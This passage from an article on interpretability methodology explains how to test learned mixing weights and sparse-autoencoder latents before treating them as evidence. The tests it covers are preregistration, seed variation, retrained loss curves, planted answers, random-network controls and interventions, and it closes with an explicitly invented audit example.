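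The positions of ordinary inputs provide better evidence. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. The model really uses the number of a sentence's subject, and singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the addition task, prompts with and without a carry were clearly separate, but both groups lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. The direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying would predict.

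## Tests to run before reading a learned value as evidence

The false carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B passed the test it was trained to pass, and researchers found its flaw only by examining the model in another way. Any learned value needs tests that it was not trained to pass. Seven such tests are useful for choice parameters, and the work they require ranges from writing a few sentences, through repeating training runs, to running experiments on the original network.

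### State which value would count against the hypothesis

After training, a researcher can make almost any value fit their hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a layer mainly uses design B. A weight of 0.9 supports it, 0.6 looks like a mild preference for B, and 0.4 might mean that B learned slowly. Researchers can prevent this by deciding before training how they will interpret the possible values.

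*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) improves a hypothesis about neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. No result could contradict the weakest version, that these neurons are the foundation of the network's function. A better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest predicts that accuracy falls in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and specifies a result that would favour a rival explanation. For a mixing weight, a comparable prediction would be that held-out loss is lowest at a weight above 0.8, and that it is higher at 0.5 by more than the variation between seeds.

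Some recent work on training formally sets its criteria before seeing the data. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) committed its thresholds and predictions to version control before the relevant data existed, and set aside three seeds for later replication. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), seven of fourteen such predictions held, four failed and three had split results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) fixes a tolerance in advance, trains separate pairs of runs, counts the pairs that agree within it, and calculates a 95% lower confidence bound on the rate of agreement. If all n pairs agree, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is only 0.37 for three pairs and 0.74 for ten.

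*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration matters more when experiments take seconds to run, because researchers can easily try many versions and report the best. It also asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, since a "prediction" may come from a result they have already seen. Checking claims against the preregistered plan is hard to automate. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes software meant to do this, but its detector found no quantitative claims in the paper's own manuscript.

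Correctly predicting a procedure's result does not validate the procedure. A researcher could have correctly predicted that thousands of latents in an L1 crosscoder would appear chat-only, although most of them were not.

### Repeat over seeds, starting values and penalties

Training once with the weight starting at 0.1 and once with it starting at 0.9 shows whether training can move it. If the two runs end far apart, the result depends on the starting point. Changing the penalty tenfold shows whether the learned value changes with the penalty, as JumpReLU thresholds can. For gates fitted to a finished model, two fits with opposite pressures test the same thing.

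Three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured value.

The latents an SAE learns can depend heavily on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different seeds on one MLP of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and some of these were easy to interpret.

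In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and matched latents using a looser criterion that compares only decoder vectors. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE designs.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
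|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

More training helped only up to a point. With 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, however, the unstable latents covered a similar subspace (set of directions) in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a match only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so each run can learn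 a different one. Even when a latent's norm or threshold differs between seeds, the group it belongs to may therefore still cover a similar subspace.

Runs with different seeds can agree and still be inaccurate. The L1 SAEs in the table are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst, and an L1 penalty can bias every run in the same direction. Runs may also share more than the researcher realizes. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, started from the same seed, so similarities between SAEs for different layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

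### Plot the loss against the value

A loss curve shows whether the learned value is better than the alternatives. The researcher fixes the weight at several values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, retrains the rest of the model each time, and plots the held-out loss, excluding any penalty terms, against the weight.

Retraining is essential. If the branches stay frozen, the squared error at weight a is

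loss(a) = loss(a\*) + (a − a\*)²·D

where a\* is the best weight for those branches and D is the average squared gap between their outputs. This curve can have a sharp minimum at the learned weight just because the branches adapted to it. With retraining, each point shows how well the whole model can do at that weight. The vision transformer with position gates, for example, lost little accuracy when it trained with every gate fixed at 0.5.

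If the retrained curve has a clear minimum away from the learned value, the optimizer probably failed to reach the best setting. If the curve is flat, the loss is no reason to prefer one value over another. If the branches can rescale their outputs, we would expect the curve to be flat in the middle and rise at both ends.

The curve still depends on how long the models train. A design that learns slowly will look worse at every weight that relies on it, and researchers can check for this by repeating a few points with longer training. Tuning the learning rate at only one weight also favours that weight. Testing five values with three seeds each takes 15 runs, and a full grid is impossible for a model with 144 learned exponents. Researchers can instead set all the exponents to a common value, or change one group at a time.

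### Train each endpoint alone

At the end of the grid where a is 0, branch B still uses parameters and compute but contributes nothing. A fairer test is to train design A by itself, with the same total parameters, compute, data and tuning effort as the combined model. Training a combined model with two copies of A is also useful. If that model does as well as the one combining A and B, the benefit comes from extra capacity or averaging rather than from anything specific to B.

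*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) shows how much the definition of an endpoint can matter. The hybrid is a neural network trained first to imitate a Bayesian model of how people form concepts, and then on people's answers. In one task, people saw a few numbers produced by a hidden program and judged which other numbers it might produce. The table gives each model's log-likelihood on new answers, where higher (less negative) values mean better predictions.

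| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 |
| Network trained only to imitate it | −31,436 |
| Network trained only on human answers | −31,465 |
| Hybrid | −28,158 |
| Bayesian model fully fitted to human answers | −28,737 |

The hybrid is far better than either endpoint in the first three rows. But the original Bayesian model had not been fitted to the human answers used to train the hybrid. Fitting both its prior and likelihood to those answers closed 82% of the gap. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the Bayesian model therefore came from fitting the human data flexibly, and a smaller part came from using a neural network. Fitting the prior alone did not help, so the conclusion also depends on how flexibly the endpoint is fitted.

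Training an endpoint also tests something different from ablating a branch. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a neuron from a finished network tests a network that trained with the neuron present. They had earlier trained networks with a penalty against neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, to find out whether networks need such neurons. These networks did about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. A network trained without selective neurons may find another solution, so this result does not show that ordinary networks don't use them.

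### Plant a known answer

The next test is to run the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer. For a mixing weight, the researcher can generate one dataset from A, one from B and one from a known mixture. If the procedure gives about 0.7 for all three, a value of 0.7 on real data means very little.

Lake and colleagues tested a method of this kind on the network that imitates their Bayesian model. The method describes a network's answers as a mixture of simple hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "multiples of 8":

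probability of yes for x ≈ (1 − γ)·Σ w_h·h(x) + γ/2

Here h(x) is 1 if hypothesis h accepts the number x and 0 otherwise, the weights w_h sum to 1, and γ allows for random answers. A small penalty favors fits that use few hypotheses. Before fitting, Lake and colleagues discard hypotheses that make identical predictions, because the data could not determine their separate weights.

They then gave the network examples generated by a known hypothesis and checked whether that hypothesis received the largest weight. It did in 97.1% of cases for mathematical rules, but in only 1.9% for intervals. They expected the low figure because neighbouring intervals are so similar. For example, "50 to 60" and "50 to 61" differ on only one number out of 100. Removing identical hypotheses still leaves nearly identical ones, so it is sensible to report a group of similar intervals.

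The high figure is also limited because Lake and colleagues kept only the mathematical cases in which the original Bayesian model could identify the rule. In a second task, with logical rules, the method was right 99.2% of the time, but it had to choose from a limited set of simple rules. Both tests checked only which hypothesis ranked first, not whether the weights were accurate. For the hybrid's answers to the examples 8, 80 and 48, the method gave "multiples of 8" a weight of 0.26 and "ending in 8" a weight of 0.24, and the tests give no reason to trust such a small difference. The method also cannot find a hypothesis that is missing from its list.

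SAEs often fail tests in which the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features in that setting and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

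Success on artificial data may not carry over to real data. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK had no similar advantage on a real language model, and they attribute its success on artificial data to the simplified setup. Easy tests therefore give better reason to distrust a method that fails than to trust one that passes.

### Run the procedure on a random network

If the choice parameter describes a finished network, the researcher can randomize its weights and repeat the procedure. A similar value would suggest that the original result came from the input data, the architecture or the fitting method rather than from anything the network learned. If the parameter trains together with the network, there is no finished network to randomize, but the researcher can shuffle the training labels as a comparable control.

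Results can depend on how the control model is randomized. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared untrained models with models whose weights were redrawn at random while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. On several measures, the redrawn models were closer to the trained ones, possibly because their weights were similar in size. Redrawn weights are therefore the better control for thresholds and decoder norms, which depend on the scale of the activations. In trained models, the number of different tokens that activated each latent rose in later layers, whereas latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

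Other measures differ in how well they separate trained from random networks. *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs for a trained Pythia model did better than SAEs for a random one on most of its supervised tests, but worse on one that checks whether latents affect only the intended concept. Simple classifiers on the raw activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so much of the information was available without any training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents were stable across seeds when GPT-2 was random, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could score well.

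Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the decoder vectors at random directions, in another they fixed the encoder vectors at random directions, and in a third they let the decoder vectors move only slightly from their random starting directions. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

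| SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across several models and designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than these baselines at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at finding concepts in 21, and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. But the margins are often small, so a good score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

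One random network is not enough for a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that with B random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a single network cannot give a p-value below 0.5, and getting below 0.05 requires at least 20. Controls that need less compute include rotating the activations at random and randomizing just one block of layers, although each tests a different alternative.

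If a network with random weights gives the same value as the trained one, that value may still describe the input text correctly. If the values differ, training has changed something relevant, though not necessarily the hypothesized mechanism.

### Intervene on the original network

A claim about mechanism needs an experiment on the network it describes. For combined models, selection by removal and branch ablation are two such experiments. For a stand-in such as a transcoder, the researcher has to change the original model's activations and check whether the model's output changes as the stand-in predicts. Latent scaling takes less work because it only measures the original activations, but without changing them it cannot show what the model uses.

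Interventions can mislead in both directions, as the compensating attention layers in Qwen3.5 and the false carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B showed.

In the causal editing test used by Korznikov and colleagues, a trained mask selects latents to copy from one input to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak. An SAE with nearly random decoder vectors scored as well as a fully trained one. The mask could choose from 73,728 latents, which may explain some of its success. A fair control would apply the same selection process to random directions, then test both selections on new prompts.

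Sometimes two explanations pass every test so far. More seeds or more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. The researcher needs an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and should report both if no such intervention is available.

### An illustrative audit

In this invented example, a combined model learns a weight of 0.7 on B, and its designers conclude that the layer works mostly by B. They then retrain the model five times, each time with the weight fixed at a different value. Runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 0.001.

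| Fixed weight on B | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.212 |
| 0.25 | 0.206 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 |
| 0.75 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.211 |

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.001, or about 0.0014. An even mixture beats A alone by 0.007, about five standard deviations, and B alone by 0.006, about four. The benefit of mixing is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

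The preference for B has no such support. The losses at 0.25 and 0.75 are equal, so a model with three quarters of its weight on A does as well as one with three quarters on B. Both losses are within 0.001 of the loss at 0.5, a difference too small to distinguish the three settings. The endpoints also differ by only 0.001, so they do not favour B either.

If every seed learned a weight near 0.7, that would show that training reliably ends there, perhaps because B learns faster, but not that the loss favours that weight. Starting some runs at 0.3 would be a quick way to investigate this. More runs at each fixed weight could show whether 0.5 is better than 0.75. Detecting a true difference of 0.001 with 80% probability would take about 16 runs at each weight. A parabola fitted to the five points has its minimum at about 0.51, which also does not support "mostly B", but a curve that is flat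 in the middle would fit almost as well.

The designers should also train a model with two copies of A and one with two copies of B. If either reaches 0.205, the benefit does not depend on mixing two different designs.

### From results to claims

The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. The last two rows apply only if the loss curve has a clear minimum near the learned value.

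| Pattern of results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The value stays near its start or follows the penalty | The value describes the training settings |
| The value repeats across seeds, but the loss curve is flat | Training favours this value, but the loss does not |
| Intermediate weights beat both ends and are about equal | Mixing lowers the loss, and the best proportions are unknown |
| The loss curve has a clear minimum near the learned value | This proportion works best in this combined model |
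| One design alone, at equal budget, matches the best mixture | The other design is unnecessary for this task |
| The procedure recovers planted answers and gives a different value on random networks | The value reflects structure that training produced in the network |
| In addition, interventions on the original network have the predicted effects and matched random ones do not | The network uses the proposed mechanism on the kinds of input tested |

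An engineer who only wants to choose a design can train each endpoint and a few fixed mixtures at equal budget, with several seeds, and compare them on held-out data that resemble the intended use. The engineer should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the extra compute. In the audit, there is no need to learn the weight, and fixing it at 0.5 is reasonable if a loss reduction of 0.006 is worth running two branches. Planted answers, random networks and interventions are needed to explain how the model works, or to rely on that explanation in conditions that the held-out data do not cover.
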